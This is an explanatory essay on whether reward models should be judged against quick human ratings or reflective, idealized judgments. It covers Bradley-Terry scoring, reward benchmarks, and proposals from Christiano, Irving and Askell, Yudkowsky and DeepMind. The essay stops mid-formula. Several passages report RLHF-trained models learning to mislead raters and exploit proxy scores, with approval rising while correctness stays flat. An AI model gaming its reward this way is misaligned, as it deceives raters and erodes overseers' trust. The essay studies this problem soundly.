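# Judgment after more time, information and deliberation as the standard for evaluating reward models

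## Reward models, raters and what their scores are checked against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to another AI system's outputs, estimating how much people would favour them. Developers train it on people's ratings, then use its scores to train the other system, which today is usually a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system in training produces far more outputs than anyone can pay people to read, so the reward model learns from a limited number of ratings and scores the remaining outputs.

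Since a reward model stands in for people, developers need to check how well it does so. They usually compare its scores with quick judgments, meaning ratings that people gave in seconds or a few minutes with little or no checking. The same people might have answered differently with an afternoon to think, a reference work to consult or a colleague to argue with. Whether a reward model should match their quick answers or their more considered ones is an open question, partly empirical and partly philosophical.

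### From pairs of answers to a score

In the standard method, a rater picks the better of two outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier than absolute scores in some domains. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

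With language models, the two clips become two replies to the same prompt. The rater's pick is the "chosen" reply and the other is the "rejected" one. To turn a pile of such pairs into a score, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If reply A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and reply B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

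When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict how often one will beat the other.

Training derives the scores from the raters' choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number (Lambert 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It scores both replies in a pair, the formula converts the gap into a probability for the rater's choice, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. In symbols, the algorithm minimizes −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), where σ is the S-shaped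 function on the right of the equation above. Only differences between scores enter the calculation, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure of value.

Developers then use the finished reward model to train the language model. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. Lambert explains that they need it because the score is at best a proxy, and a model that optimizes a proxy hard enough will find replies that score well without being better.

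RLHF is now one of several training steps. For mathematics and code, a program can often verify the answer, so developers can train on the verified result without asking a rater. That leaves reward models to score qualities such as tone, style and general helpfulness, which no program can verify and for which the correct verdict is hardest to determine.

### What an accuracy figure reports

To test a reward model, developers keep some of the rated pairs out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the usual definition of accuracy, which is the average over all pairs when a pair counts 1 if the chosen reply gets the higher score, one half if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) lowered this to 25 per cent by including only one good reply in each set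 of four. Newer tests still use pairs, and pairwise accuracy is the primary measure in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which covers legal text.

Ground truth is the set of verdicts against which a reward model's scores count as right or wrong, and test sets get it from different sources. Some use votes. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better reply, and 16,000 of these labelled pairs make up a test set called PPE Preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it and a companion set, PPE Correctness, whose problems have known answers. Malik and colleagues also chose known answers for RewardBench 2, because they thought human preferences were too subjective for testing skills. A person or a model still has to supply those answers. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, two language models judged each reply independently,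 and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed, then spot-checked the result.

Reward models do moderately well at predicting which response human voters prefer. In a check in *DualEval* (2026), two reward models picked the voters' preferred response in 57 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the subject, and both did best on mathematics. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that overall accuracy ignores calibration, meaning whether a wide gap in scores reflects a clear preference, and that the figure is only as good as the raters, who may lack the expertise the task demands. Better statistics on the same ratings would address calibration but not expertise, since a reward model can agree perfectly with raters who all missed the same mistake.

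### Three levels of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that the word "reward" can stand for.

- The **oracle reward** is what the developers truly want the system to achieve, such as a program that runs correctly. Experts without a time limit, often several of them together, typically establish it, and their work costs too much for large-scale use.
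- The **human reward** is the rating that developers collect in practice, as a rule from individuals with limited time.
- The **training reward** is the cheap automatic stand-in that the system optimizes. Usually it is a learned reward model. It can also be a fixed rule, as when Wen and colleagues counted a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests available.

Busy raters take shortcuts, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed replies that sound assertive, flatter them or run long. A reward model fitted to those approvals will give replies higher scores for these traits, and a language model trained on the scores will learn to produce them. In Wen and colleagues' own experiment, human approval rose after training while correctness hardly changed.

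Ordinary accuracy figures compare the training reward with the human reward and leave out the oracle reward. The training reward could be compared with the oracle reward instead, but the definition of the oracle reward combines what the developers truly want with what experts would conclude without a time limit, and these can differ. For a sorting program, the two match closely enough. For a letter of condolence, or advice on whether to leave a job, experts with a free week might still disagree, and it is not obvious whose preferences their verdict would express.

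A slow judgment is a rating that a person gives after extended thought, research or discussion. An idealized judgment is the verdict that the person would reach under better conditions than any actually provided, such as full information and unlimited time. Researchers can collect slow judgments if they pay for them, but nobody has ever collected an idealized judgment.

### How a rating can improve, and two ways it can change

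Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They lack relevant knowledge; a layman, for example, may not know whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions require more reasoning than a person can do, particularly in a short time. Some answers depend on a community's customs, so only its members can give them.

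The remedies on offer are more various than the word "slow" suggests:

- time, so that the rater reads the whole reply and thinks it over;
- evidence, such as the source document behind a summary or a search engine to check a claim;
- expertise, through training the rater or finding a better-qualified one;
- discussion with other raters, who may have noticed something else;
- experience of the results, as when the rater runs the program or cooks the recipe before judging it;
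- reflection on one's aims, where the rater asks what the reply was supposed to be for.

Studies often improve several conditions of judgment at once, such as time and information. To check the votes on their site, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave 160 comparisons to graduate students and told them to fact-check the replies with outside sources. Each comparison took three to five minutes. These raters had more time, more evidence and probably more expertise than the average visitor. If their verdicts differ from the visitors', we cannot tell which of these improvements was responsible.

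A verdict can also change for two different reasons. One is error correction, in which a rater changes a verdict because they learn that an output fails their existing aim. Suppose a traveller picks the larger of two suitcases as the better cabin bag, then measures it, finds that the airline will not allow it on board, and switches to the smaller one. She still wants a cabin bag, but she has learned that her first choice was not one.

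Suppose a man has always ranked holidays by how many cities they include. Over the years he comes to care more about rest, and he now ranks a week beside a lake above the five-city tour he used to prefer, though he has learned nothing new about either trip. This is value revision, a change of verdict that occurs because the rater's aims or standards have changed.

Correcting an error is easy to defend as an improvement, because the traveller's new verdict serves her old purpose better and she would agree that it does. The holidays example has no fixed purpose to appeal to, so the man's younger self could fairly complain that his older self is answering a different question. A standard that admits only corrected errors therefore stays fairly close to what raters want today, while one that also admits revised values could end up far from it. Evidence mostly produces corrections, and reflection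 on aims is the most likely source of revised values, but time, discussion and experience can each produce either.

A changed rating also doesn't show whether the rater revised their values or corrected an error. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who declared both replies bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1 per cent. In their simple model, a voter rejects both replies when the better one falls below the voter's threshold of acceptance. The threshold may have gone up, which would be close to value revision, or voters may have read more closely and noticed more flaws, which is error correction. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in both cases, because both lead to the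 same vote. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so the change was almost entirely in what voters would accept rather than in which model they preferred.

### One hundred pairs

A reward model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which human judgments it is checked against. Suppose a reward model and a group of raters each choose the better reply in 100 pairs, and the model agrees with the raters' quick choices on 75. The raters then review all 100 pairs slowly and change their minds on 20. The model's agreement with the slow verdicts could be as low as 55%, if it had first agreed with the raters on all 20 of those pairs, or as high as 95%, if it had first disagreed on all 20.

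Let *x* be the number of pairs on which the model and the slow verdict both depart from the quick one. With only two replies to choose from, both must then have landed on the same reply, so these *x* pairs are agreements. The model and the slow verdict also agree wherever neither departs from the quick one. The number of such pairs is 100 − 25 − 20 + *x*, or 55 + *x*, since subtracting both groups removes the overlap twice. The total is

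$$(55 + x) + x = 55 + 2x$$

The raters changed 20 verdicts, so *x* lies between 0 and 20, and the model's agreement with the slow verdicts lies between 55 and 95. At 55, the model reproduced every quick verdict that the raters later changed, and all 25 of its departures from the quick verdicts were mistakes by the slow standard. At 95, it matched all 20 changed verdicts. If the model's departures were unrelated to the raters' changes, *x* would be about 5 and agreement about 65.

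The quick score of 75 is consistent with all of these cases. Quick scores also can't show which of two reward models is better. A second model might match the quick raters on 80 pairs but the slow verdicts on only 60, while the first model, which matched the quick raters on 75, might match the slow verdicts on 95.

Both starting figures are realistic. Seventy-five per cent is well within the range in *DualEval*. The 20 changed verdicts are consistent with Chiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary voters agreed with fact-checking experts on 72 to 83 per cent of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90 per cent. On *VisionArena* (2024), a similar site for questions about images, the corresponding figures without ties were 72 and 77 per cent. The experts and voters were different people, so part of the gap between their verdicts is ordinary disagreement between people.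 Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement with each other to prompts that have no correct answer, and most of the extra disagreement with voters to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

*x* depends a good deal on what sort of mistakes quick raters make. Christiano and colleagues built a 10 per cent chance of a random answer into their formula to allow for slips. Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, so a reward model can learn accurately despite them and *x* can be high. But if raters share a bias towards long or confident replies, the model learns that bias too, and *x* falls towards zero.

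There are four main answers to whether the slow verdicts should be the ground truth, a question this arithmetic does not settle. The first, full reflection, is that a reward model should match what raters would conclude with complete information and unlimited thought, once their judgments and principles had reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The second is that it should match what people want now, with their factual errors corrected but their aims unchanged. The third, held by sceptics, is that there is no single answer to match, because equally defensible ways of improving a judgment lead to different verdicts and nothing determines which verdict is right. The fourth is to replace hypothetical verdicts with a real procedure, and to count as correct whatever actual people decide under stated rules about time, evidence and discussion.

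## The case for full reflection as the target

The case for full reflection starts from the four reasons Irving and Askell give in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* for mistrusting direct answers: bias, missing knowledge, limited reasoning and local customs. They expect direct answers to reflect mostly Type 1 thinking, which is fast and relies on rules of thumb, and they would like the target to combine it with slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking. Extra time alone would not be enough, because some questions need more fields of expertise than any one person has, and a sufficiently advanced AI might raise questions that need deeper expertise than any human has.

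Customs are a different sort of obstacle. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second, who decides how much to return. One community may consider it correct to return at least half. An outsider could not deduce this, but could learn it by asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return, which might differ from how much most players *do* return.

Irving and Askell believe that a right answer exists in all these cases, even if nobody can currently give it. To define it, they imagine pointing out a person's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, giving her access to all the world's knowledge, and letting her think for as long as she likes. Alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, could then mean matching "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

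Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a drug trial and quickly picks the one that reads better. On this view, a reward model should agree with the choice she would make after reading the trial report, learning the statistics in it and thinking about what the summary is for. If she would then choose the clumsier but more accurate summary, a reward model that ranks it first is right and her first rating is wrong. The standard is still her own judgment. Irving and Askell set aside the question of whether some actions are good regardless of what people think, because nobody can yet train an AI on that kind of goodness.

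### Reflective equilibrium, and a doubt about it

Irving and Askell call the idealized answer "reflective equilibrium", a term the philosopher John Rawls introduced for something slightly different. Rawls described a person who compares her particular judgments with her general principles and revises one or the other until they fit together. Suppose a rater believes that a good reply does what the user asked and no more. A student then asks for grammar corrections to an essay, and the rater prefers the reply that also points out that the essay answers the wrong question. She can restore the fit by loosening her principle or changing her mind about the reply.

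The full-reflection view requires both full information and this fit, and neither guarantees the other. A rater who had read everything might still hold a principle that clashes with half her verdicts, while a rater who knew little might be perfectly consistent.

Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether real people have such an end point. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denied that a human being is a perfectly rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing a person's errors would not reveal a finished judgment underneath. Irving and Askell add that moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain areas, in which reasoning plays a limited part. Sceptics about idealized judgment build on this worry by arguing that different ways of improving a judgment lead to different verdicts.

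Irving and Askell also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium. They would still count an AI as aligned if it recognized the disagreement and chose an action that was reasonable whichever side was right. If there were no such action, it could wait while people deliberated further, since inaction is usually safe. It is harder for a reward model to handle disagreement this way, because the natural way to record an even split over two replies is to give them nearly equal scores. The replies would also get nearly equal scores if everyone agreed that they were equally good, so a developer could not tell from the scores alone which questions people still dispute.

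### Rating an action after long thought

Paul Christiano, the first-named researcher on the 2017 Atari and robotics experiments, had earlier made two proposals along these lines. The more modest one appears in *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on Arbital. Under this proposal, an AI estimates how good its human overseer would consider each available action upon reflection, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer does not have to think at length about every action, because the AI predicts what the overseer would conclude after doing so.

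Christiano argues that the overseer only has to reflect enough to know everything the AI knows. Suppose the AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer could find out which box it is in with enough investigation, but to steer the AI towards the better choice, he only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. Once he has used at least that much evidence and thought for at least that long, the AI will choose as well by predicting his verdict as by predicting where the diamond is.

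An overseer who knows more than the AI can even do harm, depending on how he rates. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It also thinks that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Say the alternative is a slow, safe detour. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action was best and 0 to the other, the AI expects a rating of 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives onto the bridge. Now suppose that he rates by consequences, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −1,000 for a collapse. The expected rating for the bridge becomes

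$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

and the AI takes the detour. The first way of rating resembles a test set of pairs, which records which reply won and omits by how much. A fully informed verdict in that form would favour gambles that usually pay off, even when the rare failure is a disaster. The overseer can avoid this by rating how bad each outcome is, by judging on the AI's own evidence, or by doing both.

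### Rating a whole world after very long thought

Christiano's more ambitious proposal applies the same idea to entire futures. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* he writes that his preferences probably have no simple description, so he would define the utility of a possible world *w* as

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}$$

Intuitively, he would then like a powerful AI to take whichever action maximizes the expected value of *U*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The designer describes a way of finding out what is good instead of listing what is good.

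Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to turn the approach into a precise specification. It works roughly as follows.

1. Researchers measure a real person's brain in detail and define a mathematical model that predicts how that brain would respond to any input.
2. They describe, also in mathematics, a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and give the modelled person the use of it.
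3. The modelled person works out what would be good. He can create pleasant surroundings and colleagues, simulate whole worlds, and take as long as he needs.
4. He finally outputs a measure of how good things are, and the AI tries to make that measure as high as possible.

This process would need an impossible computer, so nobody ever runs it. The AI only has to reason about what the process would produce, just as people can be fairly sure, without running it, that it would give torture a low rating.

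Christiano knew of no earlier precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously bring about a catastrophe. He did not think that his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI. Its precision also made it easier to attack, and early readers did. They objected that a person with unlimited computing power might put off the question forever to entertain himself, that his first choices about his surroundings might shape everything he later came to value, and that an actual AI might be unable to work out anything useful about so vast a computation.

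One of Christiano's biggest worries was that a person who reflected for a very long time, or who found himself inside a thought experiment, might come to care less about the real world. He thought it would be much safer to use what someone would say after a few more hours at a desk.

He also thought that judging worlds was far harder than judging actions. To evaluate a future that may span billions of years, people would probably have to learn more than humanity now knows and become "radically different and wiser". Judging an action takes much less reflection, and people could actually do it with help from AI assistants. But he notes on Arbital that reflection people actually carry out has to be short, perhaps a week for each case, and nobody knows whether a week would leave the overseer well enough informed.

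This difference matters a great deal for reward models because a reply to a user is much more like an action than like the future of civilization. A developer could therefore aim for full reflection about replies without settling what the ideal society would be. Some replies raise such questions, as when a user asks whether to have children or how to vote, but a reply that shortens an email does not.

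### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known relative of these proposals is older and covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. Christiano lets one modelled person decide how to reflect, whereas Yudkowsky has the AI predict how everyone would develop, including how they would influence each other, and act only where the resulting wishes agree. He uses "distance" to measure how far each predicted view is from the person's present one. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the view; at a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument; and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Arbital's later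 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the proposal to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI on complicated targets. Scoring chatbot replies is a very different task, but distance is a useful measure for any idealized judgment.

### What developers have adopted

Google DeepMind adopted a target close to full reflection in its 2025 safety plan for artificial general intelligence. In what it calls amplified oversight, DeepMind aims for a training signal as good as a human overseer could give if she understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. DeepMind wants to address the difficulty a person faces when judging a move by AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. She may not recognize that a move is bad or that it is brilliant. If she understood every reason behind the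 move, she could judge it even if she couldn't have found it herself.

DeepMind's formulation combines elements of Christiano's two proposals. The overseer is given only the AI's own reasons, as when she rates an action, but has unlimited time to think, as when she rates a world. DeepMind suggests approximating her verdict through debate, in which copies of the AI point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. The company concedes that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and that developers might then have to model the bias and correct for it. Complete reasons and unlimited time may therefore not be enough to produce Irving and Askell's unbiased answer. The formulation also does not specify whether the overseer may change her aims while she reflects.

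Anthropic uses endorsement on reflection for a narrower purpose, to judge whether people's reliance on its AI model, Claude, is acceptable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and is used in Claude's training. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. If the person has said that they want to improve their own skills, the same help may not be in their interest. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of it.

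Askell and colleagues limit this by telling Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They seem to have in mind ordinary reflection, in which a person briefly considers whether a habit serves aims they already have. That is a short distance on Yudkowsky's scale. Such reflection also concerns how someone uses an AI over time, which a rater comparing two replies to one prompt may never see.

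### The argument in three steps

These proposals differ in scope, but the same short argument supports all of them.

1. People want others to correct their errors when acting on their behalf.
2. If the ground truth for a reward model keeps a known error, training rewards outputs that exploit the error.
3. Therefore the ground truth should not contain such errors.

Yudkowsky defends something like the first premise with his own story of two boxes. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing over box A would not really help him:

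- Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and would have been happier with B.
- He will predictably look back and wish that he had chosen B.
- He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- He would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four reasons point the same way, which is why the premise is so hard to reject for errors of fact.

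The second premise follows from how training works. Suppose quick raters compare a reply that cites an invented source with one that admits to finding none, and prefer the invented source 70 per cent of the time. A reward model that matches them perfectly will score the reply with the invented source higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and training will then make invented sources more common. Approval can then rise with hardly any gain in correctness, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

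A system can mislead people without intending to. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns from human answers might have no notion of truth separate from what people say is best. They expect the problem to get worse as AI systems become able to give plausible but subtly wrong answers.

The second premise also explains why the holders of this view want *full* reflection. If raters spend an hour on each reply, any shared error that takes two hours to find stays in the ground truth, where training can exploit it whether or not anyone knows about it. The same objection applies to every stopping point, so they go to the limit. Christiano's rule about knowing what the AI knows gives a principled reason to stop earlier, since it removes any error that the AI could have spotted. But reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it can find a flattering phrase or a misleading layout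 that raises scores without the system representing it as a trick. A limit based on what the AI knows may therefore be too low.

The argument settles only what should count as right. A reward model built to predict idealized verdicts will still make mistakes, and training can exploit those too.

### Where the argument needs another premise

Every example so far has been error correction. Value revision is harder to justify. For the man who came to prefer a lake to a five-city tour, the last two of Yudkowsky's four reasons fail. He really did want cities, and no fact would have changed his choice, so giving him the tour when he was younger would not have exploited any error of his. The first two reasons depend on when we ask him. His older self would be happier at the lake and might wish he had gone there sooner, but his younger self would have been bored there.

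To cover such cases, the argument needs a further premise, and one candidate is that people want their aims to change as reflection would change them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a darker story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, and Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not what Fred wants in the sense that matters. Part of this change corrects an error, since Fred is mistaken about his own motive. The rest revises his values, but in a way he already hopes for.

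The candidate premise is convincing for Fred but not for the holidaymaker, who never hoped to become a person who likes lakes. It has to hold separately for each person and each change. A rater may well want to lose her weakness for flattery but not her taste for short sentences.

A stronger premise would cover everyone. It holds that people's aims can themselves be mistaken, and that reflection tends to reveal the mistakes. This is at least arguable for cruel aims but odd for what someone wants from a holiday. It also relies on the objective kind of goodness that Irving and Askell set aside because no one can train on it.

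Reflective equilibrium suggests a compromise. Most people do not like to contradict themselves, so a rater whose principle conflicts with her verdict has made an error somewhere by her own standards. The first premise then applies to her without further assumptions, but it only establishes that she has to change something. One rater might resolve the contradiction by loosening her principle and another by reversing her verdict, and they would then disagree about which reply is better.

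Someone who welcomes changes to her values may still hesitate to approve ones she cannot foresee. Yudkowsky would therefore accept the conclusions of distant reflection more readily as grounds for forbidding an action than for requiring one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A reward model trained on pairs of replies cannot follow this rule, because only the difference between the two scores counts. Any objection that lowers one reply's score helps the other reply by the same amount.

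## The case for what people actually want now

A standard based on full reflection lets a wiser version of a person reject her aims as well as correct her mistakes. The second view holds that a system should serve the wants she has now, and that nobody may overrule her on the ground that a wiser version of her would want something else.

The word "wants" is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between aligning an AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Following instructions to the letter can go badly wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. We infer revealed preferences from what people do, which includes their mistakes. So the view is most plausible as a claim about intentions, meaning what the person is trying to get. It also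 allows limits that protect others. Someone who asks for help with a fraud does want that help, but the reason to refuse is the harm to the victims, whether or not the fraudster would agree on reflection.

### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists faced the same question when they found that people's choices depend on details that ought not to matter. In one experiment, students offered a choice between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The two figures conflict, but it is far from obvious which is mistaken.

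A common response is to treat such inconsistencies as errors, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and measure her welfare by that. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes this approach. Its main example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge". Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to make customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. They count a decision as bad if the customer would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard is close to Irving and Askell's definition of the idealized answer.

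The critique runs as follows.

1. Purified preferences can guide the director only if they do not depend on the display. If a customer's corrected preference still favoured whatever stood at the front, the director would be no wiser.
2. The preferences are supposed to be the customer's own judgments, so they cannot get their consistency from an outside measure such as calories.
3. The customer must therefore be capable of some kind of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered with it. Infante and colleagues call the owner of this reasoning the "inner rational agent", and picture it trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.
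4. Psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. As the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out, rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do. Economists who purify preferences explain the errors and take the rationality for granted.

Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 can serve as the inner agent, though it is an obvious candidate. System 2 is Kahneman's name for what Irving and Askell call Type 2 thinking. System 1, its fast counterpart, evolved first and must once have worked without it. System 2 seems mainly to help when System 1 has difficulty, and nothing suggests that it could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

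They test the idea on a customer called Joe, who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless there is a formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he may conclude that neither option is better overall. He still feels Joe's pull towards the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. If we insisted that he adopt a fixed ranking, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from that choice.

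*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her preferences fit together. An economist who appeals only to structural rationality does not have to assume a hidden reasoner. This answers the psychological objection, but there is usually more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent.

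The statistician Leonard Savage had this experience with his own theory. He preferred a guaranteed 500,000 dollars to a gamble that offered a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000. These preferences conflict under his theory, which doesn't determine which one to give up. Savage redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, reversed the second preference, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

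Their critique has limits. They accept that a household makes a mistake when it picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy, because price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's judgment. They also leave aside whether governments should be paternalistic. The critique also doesn't show that present wants are consistent or settled, since Joe has no settled want between cake and fruit today either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider it unclear what it means to align an AI with one person whose preferences conflict across contexts. The critique removes a rival to present wants, but using present wants as the standard needs a separate defence.

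### Auditing, paternalism and a light thriller

One practical defence of using present wants as the standard is that they can be checked. If a developer claims that a reward model matches what raters want, an auditor can ask the same raters again, recruit new ones, or have them explain their choices. An auditor can't fully check a claim about what raters would conclude after unlimited thought, because raters can only think for a limited time. Being easy to check is an advantage in a standard that companies apply to their own products, but it doesn't make the standard correct, since reply length is just as easy to check and would be a poor standard.

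A hypothetical verdict also gives power to whoever specifies it. Suppose raters like blunt replies. One developer regards this as a bias and removes it from the idealized verdict, while another regards it as a taste and keeps it. Both can claim to be predicting the raters' own better judgment. Infante and colleagues compare such corrections with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so he has not made a mistake, and the parent overrules him openly. A planner who describes other people's choices as mistakes can overrule them while appearing only to help, which makes the paternalism harder to see and contest.

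Choosing the raters, the instructions and the time limit for quick ratings also involves value judgments, as defenders of full reflection can point out. But an outsider can inspect those choices and see what the raters actually answered.

The third argument is that the output should suit the user's tastes at the time she asks. Suppose a user asks for a light thriller to read on a flight. After ten years of studying literature, she might find such books thin and choose a demanding modernist novel instead. But a chatbot that recommends the modernist novel today has failed her. Experiments could test whether reflection changes tastes in this way, but even if it does, her later taste doesn't show what she would enjoy on this flight. Her later knowledge might be useful, though, since she could identify thrillers whose plots stop making sense halfway through.

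A defender of full reflection could say that the scholar would also name a thriller if we asked him what the passenger should read on this flight, instead of what he would read himself. That is a good answer, but it requires the idealized judge to take the passenger's present aim as given, which is the main requirement of the second view.

### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano proposed defining a good future by very long reflection, but he has also defined alignment without mentioning reflection. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave essentially the same definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

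The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is still aligned if H prefers oranges. Knowing more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano also expects an aligned assistant to handle its uncertainty as H would like. Before buying fruit, it should consider how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of H's preference, and how annoying H would find a question.

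An alignment researcher can therefore hold a modest form of the present-wants view, in which the assistant tries to serve H's wants as H understands them, asks when it is unsure, and leaves it to H to improve H's values. The researcher can work on building such an assistant without first deciding what an ideal H would want. But this is only one way to complete the definition. Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and counts working out its meaning as part of the alignment problem.

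Reward models score outputs, and a rater who wanted oranges will give apples a low rating even if the assistant meant well. To label that rating right or wrong, a developer has to specify what the rater wants.

### When behaviour misreports what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the simplest account of what people want, that they want what they choose, can fail badly even when nobody means any harm. It opens with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest, still eating, hopes someone will take it away.

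Their model applies this to an online feed. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive System 1 and a deliberative System 2. Users see one item after another.

- With probability *p*, an item appeals to System 1, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".
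- If the item does not appeal to System 1, System 2 decides whether to stay.
- While System 2 is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, System 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1.

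A session thus has a phase that the user wants, lasting 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an overrun that she does not want, lasting *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Her expected benefit and the expected length of the session are

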